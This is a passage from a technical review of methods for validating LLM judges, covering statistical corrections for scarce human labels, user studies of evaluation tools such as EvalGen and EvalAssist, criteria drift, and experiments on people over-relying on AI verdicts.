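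Suppose three editors label 100 summaries, and the judge and the first editor are each compared with the other two editors. The judge and the first editor are equally close to them on 74 summaries, the judge is closer on 10, and the first editor is closer on 16. The judge is therefore at least as close as the first editor on 84% of summaries, and the first editor is at least as close as the judge on 90%. Under the allowance for experts, the judge's share must be clearly above 70%, which it is. The allowance for crowdworkers raises the threshold to 80%, and 84% isn't far enough above that to be sure. A judge with the same verdicts can therefore pass or fail depending on how much the team values the saving. It can also pass even if it matches the panel less well than every person on it does.

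Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, two of which couldn't process images:

| Dataset | Task | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | How two associated words are related | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Which chatbot conversation is better | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | How news articles present climate change | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
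| CEBaB-A | Opinions on four aspects of a restaurant | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of news summaries | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

The models did best on restaurant reviews and news framing. None passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4 had shown high agreement with people on it in 2023. The small panel may be part of the reason. Each comparison had only about two labels, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. It is hard to show that anyone matches the rest of a panel well when the rest of the panel is inconsistent.

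A single result can also hide differences between criteria. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average over all four criteria when the prompt included four labelled examples. On the skin photographs, all the models passed for colour features but did less well on shape.

The result depends on the panel, since a team could recruit careless raters and then show that its judge beats them. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed with one another. The test also favors the majority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on every item, a judge that always gives the panel's most common label would be at least as close to the other raters as the person left out, so passing doesn't mean that the judge reflects minority opinions.

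Passing the test also doesn't make the judge's average correct. A judge could beat most of the panel on individual items and still pass 8% too many summaries, as the newspaper's judge does. A team that reports a pass rate therefore also needs to correct that rate.

### Planning how many labels to collect

Researchers often collect human labels to show that a judge agrees with people, then leave those labels out of the final result. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes treating the human ratings as the main data and the judge's ratings as a supplement. The judge rates every item, and people rate a random subset. The estimator combines a prediction of the missing human ratings with a correction from the observed ones. Because the researcher sets each item's chance of human review, the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, though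 it becomes less precise.

This allows a team to plan the number of labels in advance. It first works out n*, the number of human ratings it would need without a judge. If N is the number of items the judge rates and R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions from the judge, the required number n of human ratings follows from Kim's variance formula:

1/n = 1/N + (1/n* − 1/N) / (1 − R²)

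With n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, the team needs 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 items and 93 if it rates 400. The number of human ratings can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge rates. Dorner and colleagues derived the same limit. The newspaper's judge, with an R² of 0.32, would need at least 136 human ratings to match the precision of 200.

The team has to estimate R² from a small pilot study, and an error can make the result much less precise than planned. If the team planned for an R² of 0.70 and collected 65 ratings, but the true value was 0.32, its result would be only as precise as one from 94 human ratings instead of the intended 200.

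R² can also vary between types of item. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. It is then more efficient for people to rate a larger share of the items on which the judge is weaker. In one example, the judge rates 500 items of a type with an R² of 0.8 and 500 with an R² of 0.3. The plan that needs the fewest human labels has people rate 33 of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Checking both types at the same rate would take about 101 by the same formula, so the reduction is modest. The largest reduction in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, and the reduction was barely 2% when the two R² values were 0.6 and 0.3.

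*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects the items people label to measure a judge's agreement with human assessments. Several other models first score every item, and the method calculates how well the judge agrees with those models. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which this agreement is closest to its value over all items. People label only that subset. This helps avoid the unusually easy or hard items that a single random subset might contain.

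Across 15 datasets, this method lowered the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection, and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. The benefit was smaller for deciding whether a judge was good enough to use, where the method beat random selection in 65% of comparisons. It works only if disagreement among models helps predict where the judge and people disagree. A team can't assume this, because Cong and colleagues found little overlap on SummEval between the items that are hard for people and those that are hard for judges.

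### Safety limits and bounded error rates

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a system fails too often. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the judge's error rates to decide this and allow for the uncertainty in those rates. Their test caps the chance (for example, at 5%) of approving a system whose true failure rate is at or above the allowed limit.

Suppose the newspaper's editors correct every summary anyway, so they will accept the summariser if fewer than 45% of its summaries fail. The judge fails 63.2% of bad summaries (48 of 76) and 9.7% of good ones (12 of 124). If exactly 45% were bad, it would therefore fail 0.45 × 0.632 + 0.55 × 0.097, or 33.7%. To be sure that the true rate is lower, the newspaper needs the judge's failure rate to be clearly below that:

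threshold = a′ − 1.645 × √[a′(1 − a′)/N + a² × t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here a is the 45% limit, a′ is the 33.7%, t and f are the rates at which the judge fails bad and good summaries, N is 10,000, and n₁ and n₀ are the 76 bad and 124 good summaries in the sample. The last two terms under the root allow for error in t and f. The judge failed 30% of the 10,000 summaries, which is above the threshold of 28.9%, so the newspaper can't approve the summariser.

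A simple test on the editors' 200 labels would approve it, because the editors failed 38%, which is below the 39.2% threshold without a judge. The judge makes the decision harder here because the uncertainty about its error rates outweighs the benefit of 10,000 verdicts. If the newspaper knew the rates exactly, the threshold would be 33.0% and the judge's 30% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". They prove when a judge helps, and experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies supported the theory. They accept that prediction-powered methods are often better at recognising a safe system, but argue that explicit error rates help a team see what is wrong with its judge and choose another.

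*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two judge error rates but estimates them together with the system's failure rate. The method is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values of the three rates that make the labelled sample and the judge's other verdicts most probable. When human labels are scarce, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so the paper restricts each one to a range.

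The range comes from the human-labelled sample and is wider when the sample is smaller. The newspaper's judge passed 28 of 76 bad summaries, which gives a range of roughly 31% to 43% for the share of bad summaries it passes. If it had passed 7 of 19, the share would be the same but the range would be about 26% to 50%. A range that is too wide has no effect on the result, but one that is too narrow may bias it by excluding the true rate.

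Dorner and colleagues' ceiling applies only to unbiased methods, and this method accepts some bias to reduce random error. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. It fell by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped items by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these best cases are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more human labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels, which is also when a mistaken range is hardest to notice.

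### What the methods assume about the labels

All of these corrections treat the human label as the right answer. Kim explicitly assumes that human ratings are the gold standard for something well defined, and Feng and colleagues assume that every answer has one fixed correct label. The alternative annotator test doesn't need a single correct label, but it still measures the judge against the rest of the human panel.

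The margins of error therefore account for chance in which items people labelled, but not for who labelled them. If a stricter group of editors had failed ten more of the newspaper's 200 summaries, the estimate would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.57, a change almost as large as the best-weighted version's margin of error. Rating indeterminacy causes a similar problem, because the formulas treat a forced choice between two defensible labels as fact.

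Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally when cheap, error-prone labels from crowdworkers stand in for those of experts. If the crowd's majority is less accurate than the model it evaluates, even an unlimited number of crowd labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

The labelled items must also be a random sample of the outputs that the team wants to measure. If editors label whichever summaries are at hand, or the summariser changes after they finish, the average difference between editors and judge may not apply to the other 10,000. The formulas would still give an estimate with a narrow margin of error, and the team could not detect the mistake from the judge's verdicts.

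## User studies: tools that leave the final judgement to people

Statistical corrections for a judge need people who already know which outputs they would pass. Human-computer interaction researchers study how people work this out and whether a judge can help them do so. They build a tool in which a person and a judge evaluate the same outputs, watch people work with it and interview them afterwards. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups the field's methods into experiments, participatory design (in which the people a system affects help design it) and qualitative research such as interviews, and contrasts them with work that treats accuracy and similar metrics as the ultimate goal.

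These researchers therefore study whether people understand the judge's verdicts, how much control they have over them, how much effort the work takes and how much they trust the result, as well as how often they agree with the judge.

### Checking outputs by hand and with EvalLM

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EvalLM*, first interviewed eight people who wrote prompts for new applications. All eight evaluated the outputs themselves and tested each prompt change on only one to three inputs. Considering several criteria at once made the work tiring. Four of them looked only at the most important criteria. One of the four also worked on a single criterion at a time, but another said this failed because a prompt change that improved one quality could spoil another that had been fine.

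EvalLM, the tool they then built, automates part of this work. The user writes two versions of a prompt and describes the criteria in ordinary language, such as how familiar the objects in a science analogy are to children. An AI judge compares the outputs of the two prompts on each criterion and explains its assessments. A model also reviews the criteria and suggests more specific ones.

Twelve people evaluated outputs both with EvalLM and by hand. With the tool, they examined twice as many outputs, needed 59% fewer revisions to reach a prompt that satisfied them, and were happier with their criteria. The tool saved work, but these figures don't show that the final prompts were better. A participant who relied on the judge might have stopped revising sooner because it overlooked a fault.

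### EvalGen: choosing checks to fit a person's grades

On EvalLM's software page, Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a panel where users can rate a few outputs themselves and see how accurately the judge matches them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, point out that the EvalLM user study did not include this feature. They made such a comparison the centre of their own tool, EvalGen, which works in five steps:

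1. The user supplies a prompt and the outputs it produced. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt, and the user edits them, deletes some or adds others. The user can also grade a few outputs before seeing any suggestions.
2. For each criterion, the user chooses between a judge and ordinary code. Code can count words, while a judge can assess tone.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each candidate is a short program or a judge prompt that passes or fails an output.
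4. While the candidates run on all the outputs, the user grades a sample with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best fits the grades. A report card then displays how well the chosen checks match them.

EvalGen measures the fit of a set of checks with two rates, where "good" and "bad" refer to the user's grades:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs

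false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs

It combines them into a single score, the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

A check that passes everything has a coverage of 0 and therefore an alignment of 0, even if most outputs are good and its percent agreement is high.

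Suppose an editor has graded 16 summaries, 10 good and 6 bad, and the tool has three candidate prompts for checking faithfulness:

| Candidate prompt | Bad summaries it fails | Good summaries it fails | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary broadly accurate? | 3 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Does the article support every statement? | 5 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
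| Could anyone object to any wording? | 6 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

EvalGen would keep the prompt that asks about every statement. The user can also set a limit on false failures. The limit in the user study was 20%, which would rule out the prompt about wording, whatever its coverage.

A set of checks can fail more good outputs than any single check in it, because an output that fails one check fails the whole set. If the editor added a length check that wrongly failed a different good summary, the false failure rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.20. A thumbs down also doesn't record which criterion the output failed, so if only one of the six bad summaries is too long, even a perfect length check has a coverage of 0.17.

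EvalGen also chooses which outputs the user grades. For each output, it adds up the pass rates of the checks that the output fails, since failing a check that most outputs pass is stronger evidence of a fault than failing one that rejects nearly everything. It then alternates between outputs with high and low totals so that the user sees both good and bad ones. In a test with 16 grades per task, this method produced better-fitting checks than random selection, whose results varied widely over ten trials.

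Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses both the criteria and the checks automatically. One task was to extract information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the outputs and two of the researchers graded all of them. EvalGen received only 16 of the grades for each task, while SPADE received them all:

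| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen, using criteria that people had chosen, did as well as SPADE or better with about half as many checks. Some of SPADE's checks tested for qualities that nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical notes. But neither tool was good enough to work alone. Two thirds of the bad medical outputs passed every check, and including personal information was a common fault in that task. The product checks rejected 39% of the good descriptions. The researchers also wrote EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the test does not show how well other users would have chosen criteria.

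The researchers watched nine practitioners who had experience building products on language models. The participants had to check a prompt that had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes and said aloud what they were thinking.

Six participants asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading five to ten outputs. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted, although participants usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. The two who graded first found it useful, and one of them discovered rules that the prompt did not mention. Some of the others regretted not grading first.

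Participants used the report card to throw out checks that fitted badly. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the remaining checks matched their grades, four people answered 5 or 6, one answered 4, and four answered between 1 and 3.

More grades would not always have helped. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, and two participants received the same code for it, which checked for the # symbol. One of them accepted outputs that listed "Nike" without the symbol. The other wanted the tool to reject "Nike" too if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag. All the code that GPT-4 wrote for this person checked only for the symbol, so the tool had no better candidate to select. Participants who could program wanted to read and edit such code directly. They found judge prompts harder to trust because they could not correct them as easily.

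### Criteria drift

Grading also changed what the participants wanted. Two of them had a criterion that every item the model picked out should be a proper noun, the name of a particular person or thing. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most items were proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add new criteria when they saw unfamiliar kinds of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. This made the labels more reliable but less valid, because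 they no longer recorded what the person thought.

Drift is a problem for any study that treats human labels as a fixed set of correct answers. Suppose an editor grades 100 summaries of articles about road closures. For the first 40, the editor fails every summary that omits how long the closure lasts, but then decides that a reopening date is just as good. Ten of those 40 summaries failed only because of the old rule. A judge that applies the new rule perfectly will agree with only 90% of the editor's labels, so it will seem to make mistakes. An estimate of the pass rate from these labels will be 10 points too low, and no correction in the statistical literature will reveal this, because the corrections all rely on the labels.

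The editor could solve this by regrading the first 40. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers do the same when they revise a rubric partway through a pile of assignments. But this may work only while the outputs stay similar. Next month's summariser may make a kind of mistake the editor has never considered. Shankar and colleagues therefore doubt that criteria ever settle completely. They compare this to courts of law, where new cases keep coming in, and question whether there is a true set of labels for researchers to collect.

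Their study is too small and short to establish this. The participants worked on a task someone else had chosen, so part of the drift may have been ordinary learning that would have stopped after a few hours. Other evidence suggests that such learning doesn't explain all of it. Five of the eight people in the EvalLM interviews also said they discovered criteria by looking at outputs, and they were talking about their own applications. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people whose criteria evolve as they work, and *CoPrompter* (2024) lets users revise a generated list of evaluation questions as their goals become clearer.

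None of this shows how many labels people would change, or whether they change fewer with practice. Both probably depend on what people are asked to judge. In the trivia study, individual raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, which leaves little room for drift. Labels for qualities such as tone or usefulness deserve more suspicion, particularly if the raters went through the outputs only once.

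### EvaluLLM and EvalAssist: ways to reach agreement

Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues studied the same difficulty in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), using EvaluLLM, a tool for comparing several models on one task. Eight practitioners at a large technology company used it to find the best model for writing news headlines. They described a good headline in an empty text box, and a judge compared the models' headlines in pairs and ranked the models. They could then choose the best headlines themselves, without seeing which model had written them, and the tool calculated how often the judge agreed with them.

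Participants wanted more help and control than the tool gave them. One struggled to write criteria before seeing any headlines. Others asked for templates, for separate results on each criterion instead of one overall win rate, and for the exact prompt that the judge received. They also wanted to try their criteria on a few outputs before paying for a full run. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with a small but varied sample.

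Many of the same researchers then built EvalAssist, which follows this plan. The user writes a criterion, picks one of four open models as the judge, and enters the verdicts they expect for a few outputs. The tool displays the judge's verdicts beside the expected ones, with an explanation for each and a warning if reordering the options changed the verdict. Once satisfied, the user can export the criterion and apply it to a whole dataset.

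Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested EvalAssist with 15 practitioners from their own company. The participants judged summaries of a news article, the inclusiveness of invitations to an office Christmas party, and the faithfulness of a chatbot's answers to a company document. They did each task once with direct assessment and once with pairwise comparison, and stopped when they were satisfied with their criterion.

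Participants ran 131 evaluations in total, or about 1.5 per task. They averaged 0.72 more runs per task with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison, which implies averages of about 1.8 and 1.1. Most pairwise tasks must therefore have ended after one run, so the study provides little evidence about how people refine a criterion for pairwise comparison. Direct assessment may have prompted more runs because it has more parts to edit, including the scale and the definition of each level.

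Participants could resolve a disagreement with the judge by rewriting the criterion, switching to another judge or changing the verdict they had expected. With direct assessment, the most common change was making the definition more specific (37% of changes), while switching judges accounted for 18%. Some participants changed their expected verdicts partway through, often because the judge's explanation had convinced them.

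An illustration of the tool's interface gives a case where any of the three would work. The article is about the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*. The user expects one of four summaries to pass, but the judge fails them all and explains that this one merely copies the article's opening. Agreement is therefore three out of four. Each of these changes could raise it to four out of four:

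| Change | Why it might be an improvement | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The user rewrites the criterion to allow copying | The judge now has the user's real standard | The new wording may fit only these four summaries |
| The user switches to another judge | The new judge may understand the criterion better | It may agree only by luck |
| The user decides that the summary should fail | The user may have noticed a real fault | The explanation may be persuasive but wrong |

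The agreement figure is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether the judge has moved towards the person or the person towards the judge. Participants' comments suggest that both kinds of problem occur. One said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had. Another complained that it ignored the criterion and imposed its own views.

Ashktorab and colleagues also saw criteria become too narrow. One participant required a summary to mention Leigh's dress, its price and the date, a criterion that is useless for any other article. This is the same mistake as fitting an adjustment and testing it on the same items. The researchers recommend that tools let people work with examples from several articles.

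Participants also disagreed about what the criteria meant. Some thought an inclusive invitation had to mention every major winter holiday, while others thought it could not mention any. One person thought inclusiveness was about money and checked that gifts would cost no more than $40. An AI judge that closely matched one of these people would often contradict another, so a company's staff would have to agree on what a criterion meant before the company could assess how well a judge applied it.

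Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison and four thought that it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct assessment liked the control it gave them, while those who preferred pairwise comparison found its criteria easier to write. Participants rated explanations as more helpful with direct assessment, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale, but the tool also made explanations easier to see in that format. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats, but a study of only 15 people could have missed a real difference.

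### Evalet: judging parts of an output

When a judge gives only an overall score and a short explanation, the user still has to find the passages behind the score. In *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the judge picks out the fragments of a text that matter for a criterion, describes what each one does, and rates each description as positive or negative. In one example, a text for a young child describes immune cells as firing tiny guns. The fragment is rated positively for engagement, because it brings the cells to life, and negatively for age suitability, because it uses war imagery. A map groups similar fragments from all the outputs, so a user can see whether a fault is common and whether the judge treats similar fragments alike.

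Ten practitioners tried both Evalet and a version with only overall scores and explanations. With Evalet, they identified 48% more cases where the judge was inconsistent or differed from their judgement. They were also more confident that they could fix the faults they found in the outputs. With the other version, many gave up on the judge and read the outputs themselves.

The increase suggests that people can check specific claims more easily than a single number. Part of the increase may come from the format, since a judge that rates six fragments gives the user six verdicts to reject instead of one. The participants' own judgement was also the standard, so the count could include cases where the judge was right.

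The researchers also tested the method without users. On the chat and safety questions of RewardBench, it picked the answer that people preferred in 80% of pairs, compared with 76% when the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave an overall score from 1 to 5. Fragments produce a finer score, which helps to separate two poor answers that would both get a low overall mark. But the score is the share of positive fragments, so all fragments count equally. A summary of the bridge closure with four accurate statements and a fifth that said "six months" instead of "six weeks" would score 80%. The judge also sometimes failed to take context into account. When a user asked how to stab a balloon, it marked several harmless sentences in the answer as harmful.

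### The two research aims compared

Machine learning researchers who want a judge to replace the human label and human-computer interaction researchers who want to help a person judge respond differently to a disagreement:

| | Replacing the human label | Helping the final evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers hold fixed | The outputs, the criterion and the human labels | The person's right to decide |
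| What changes when person and judge differ | The judge | The criterion, the judge or the person's own verdict, as the person chooses |
| What counts as success | High agreement on held-out items, or fewer human labels for the same precision | The person finds more faults, understands the verdicts and has less work |
| Whose verdict is final | The panel's during the test, the judge's afterwards | The person's |
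| What may go unnoticed | The judge matches labels that are wrong or out of date | The person accepts the judge's mistakes |

Many papers combine both kinds of research, though the contrast between them is useful. EvalGen is a tool for people, but its selection algorithm follows the machine learning approach. It treats the user's grades as correct, tries several checks and keeps the one with the highest score, even though the same paper reports that users' grades keep changing. The report card uses the same grades that selected the checks, so the checks will usually appear to match the user's judgement better than they would on new outputs. EvalGen also does not pick the graded outputs at random, so a team can't use the two rates in a standard statistical correction as if they described all the outputs. The participants partly compensated by reviewing the checks' results on outputs they had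 not graded.

People's right to the final verdict is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because they may set the rules but leave most individual cases to the judge. If someone grades 16 of 100 outputs, the checks grade the other 84 unless the person looks at them. Some EvalGen users wanted to run their checks inside a live product, where they would block outputs before anyone saw them. One EvaluLLM user hoped to improve the judge until it agreed with people reasonably well and then let it run freely. EvalAssist's export function serves the same purpose.

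Some machine learning papers also take approaches typical of human-computer interaction research. Kim's statistical method uses the judge only to supplement human ratings, and Szymanski and colleagues looked at specialists' written reasons as well as agreement figures.

The two aims therefore seem to suit different stages of the same work. While people are still deciding what they want, it makes little sense to treat their labels as fixed, and a tool that helps them revise a criterion is more useful than a precise kappa. Once they have decided, the judge still has to be tested on whether it applies the criterion correctly to new outputs. The labels for that test should come from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts. Otherwise some of the agreement may exist only because the verdicts influenced people, whether or not they noticed.

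### Who took part and what the researchers measured

The user studies of these tools had 8 to 15 participants each, and several recruited from a single company or university. Most participants worked with language models professionally, could read code, and knew that judges make mistakes. An editor or a nurse might trust a judge more, or have firmer criteria from the start.

The sessions were too short to show how people use such a tool over time. Only three of EvalGen's nine users went back for a second round of criteria, although more than half said they would have liked to. The studies also ended before anyone had to maintain their criteria while the underlying model changed, which is when drift should matter most.

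The models used as judges in these studies are all now old. The order of the responses affected the verdict in 35% of EvalAssist's evaluations, which used models such as Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3, but order has much less effect on judges from 2026. Complaints that a judge ignored the criterion might also be rarer today. Better models are less likely to remove criteria drift, because it comes from people changing their own criteria. They could also write more convincing explanations, which would help people when the judge is right but harm their judgement when it is wrong.

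The most serious gap is that the researchers mostly measured participants' satisfaction, trust in the judge and confidence, rather than whether the verdicts were correct. All three can rise while the verdicts get worse. Researchers did test EvalGen and Evalet against independent human labels, but they ran the tools themselves. When practitioners used the tools, their own opinion was the only standard. To test whether a tool leads people to better verdicts, researchers would need to give them outputs with known faults and count how many faults they catch with and without the judge's help.

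## Experiments on people who review a model's judgements

Many teams have an AI judge label everything first and then ask a person to confirm or change each verdict. The person's final answer may differ from the one they would have given alone, because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a system's wrong verdicts and end up less accurate than they would have been without it.

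### Suggested labels and majority votes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about community support and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels, including one for the influence of family and friends on health decisions. The crowdworkers ticked every label that applied. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

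A control group worked without help, and three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. One group saw a list of "Suggested tags" below the excerpt. Another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. For the third, the page had already highlighted the suggestions among the answer options. The researchers then measured how many of GPT-4's suggestions people had also chosen:

overlap = suggested labels that enough people chose / all labels that GPT-4 suggested

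| Votes needed for a label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, and the 38% is for highlighting. In a repeat with suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap at three votes was 65%. A majority vote partly cancels out individual mistakes, but all five people saw the same suggestions, so they could all make the same mistake.

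People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident and said they understood the task better. Participants answered two simple check questions wrongly about 12% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. But these questions had nearly unanimous answers, so they could detect people who had stopped reading but not people who accepted debatable suggestions.

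### How reviewed labels raise a judge's score

Researchers often score a model's labels with F1, which combines two shares:

precision = labels that both the model and people gave / labels the model gave

recall = labels that both gave / labels people gave

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a newspaper's model tags 20 of 200 reader comments as complaints about cost. In this made-up example, its tags are the same in both rows:

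| | Tags from people | Tags from both | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People work alone | 15 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| People see the model's tags first | 22 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The model seems much better in the second row only because the people's tags have changed. The same thing happened in the experiment, where GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. It stayed at 0.81 for a label about life after the pandemic, where people had largely agreed with GPT-4 from the start.

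A team with only the reviewed labels would conclude that GPT-4 was well aligned with its annotators. The annotators would also agree more with one another, so measuring their agreement, the usual check on the quality of human labels, would not reveal the problem. According to the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, teams often feed people's corrections back to the judge as examples, so mistakes that people fail to correct can affect its later verdicts.

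Suggestions can also change what a study finds. By majority label, the control group identified four excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data, while the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions in a list identified 19. A health department could draw quite different conclusions about residents' reasons from the two sets of labels.

### Correction or anchoring

Some of those 15 extra labels may be right. Crowdworkers agreed only weakly to moderately in a preliminary test, and someone who checks 20 labels for every excerpt can easily overlook one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, for example, annotators didn't label an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but the model did. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so their results can't show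 how much of the change was correction and how much was anchoring.

To distinguish anchoring from using the model as a reminder, researchers need reference labels from people who never saw the model's output, a group that works without help, and separate results for items the model got right and wrong. If people use the model as a reminder and still think for themselves, their accuracy should rise when the model is right and not fall when it is wrong. Anchoring would lower their accuracy on the items the model got wrong.

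Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used this design at Google DeepMind. They had reference labels for whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini was accurate. Crowdworkers checked the sentences, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. These are results for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
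|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The AI's verdicts and reasoning helped people most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right, without doing harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that a fact-checker can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

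In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores lowered it. A team therefore can't assume from one test that a display will keep working.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, with short explanations. On questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's first answer was right and by an insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence than the fact-checking result because accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong. They also noticed that people stuck with the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

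Explanations may not help people decide when to trust a recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write reasons for another AI's predictions about people's income and reoffending. GPT-4 wrote reasons supporting each prediction, right or wrong, and showing all of them did not significantly improve participants' decisions. Using an algorithm to choose which reasons to show did reduce over-reliance.

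These tasks had correct answers, whereas the New York labels were partly a matter of interpretation. Crowdworkers with no connection to the speakers may have had weak opinions about the labels and so accepted suggestions more readily. Schroeder and colleagues did not test specialists or members of the community, who might have been less likely to accept them.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

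The simplest remedy is to hide the judge's verdict until the person has recorded their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this order in two experiments on criminal cases. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence in three cases. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other gave their own judgement first.

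Across the two experiments, wrong AI assessments made people less accurate, especially when they saw the assessments before judging. In an earlier study of food choices that Agudo and colleagues describe, people who chose first also did better when the AI was wrong, but they still over-relied on it to some extent. An evaluation team should therefore record each person's first judgement, even if the person later changes it.

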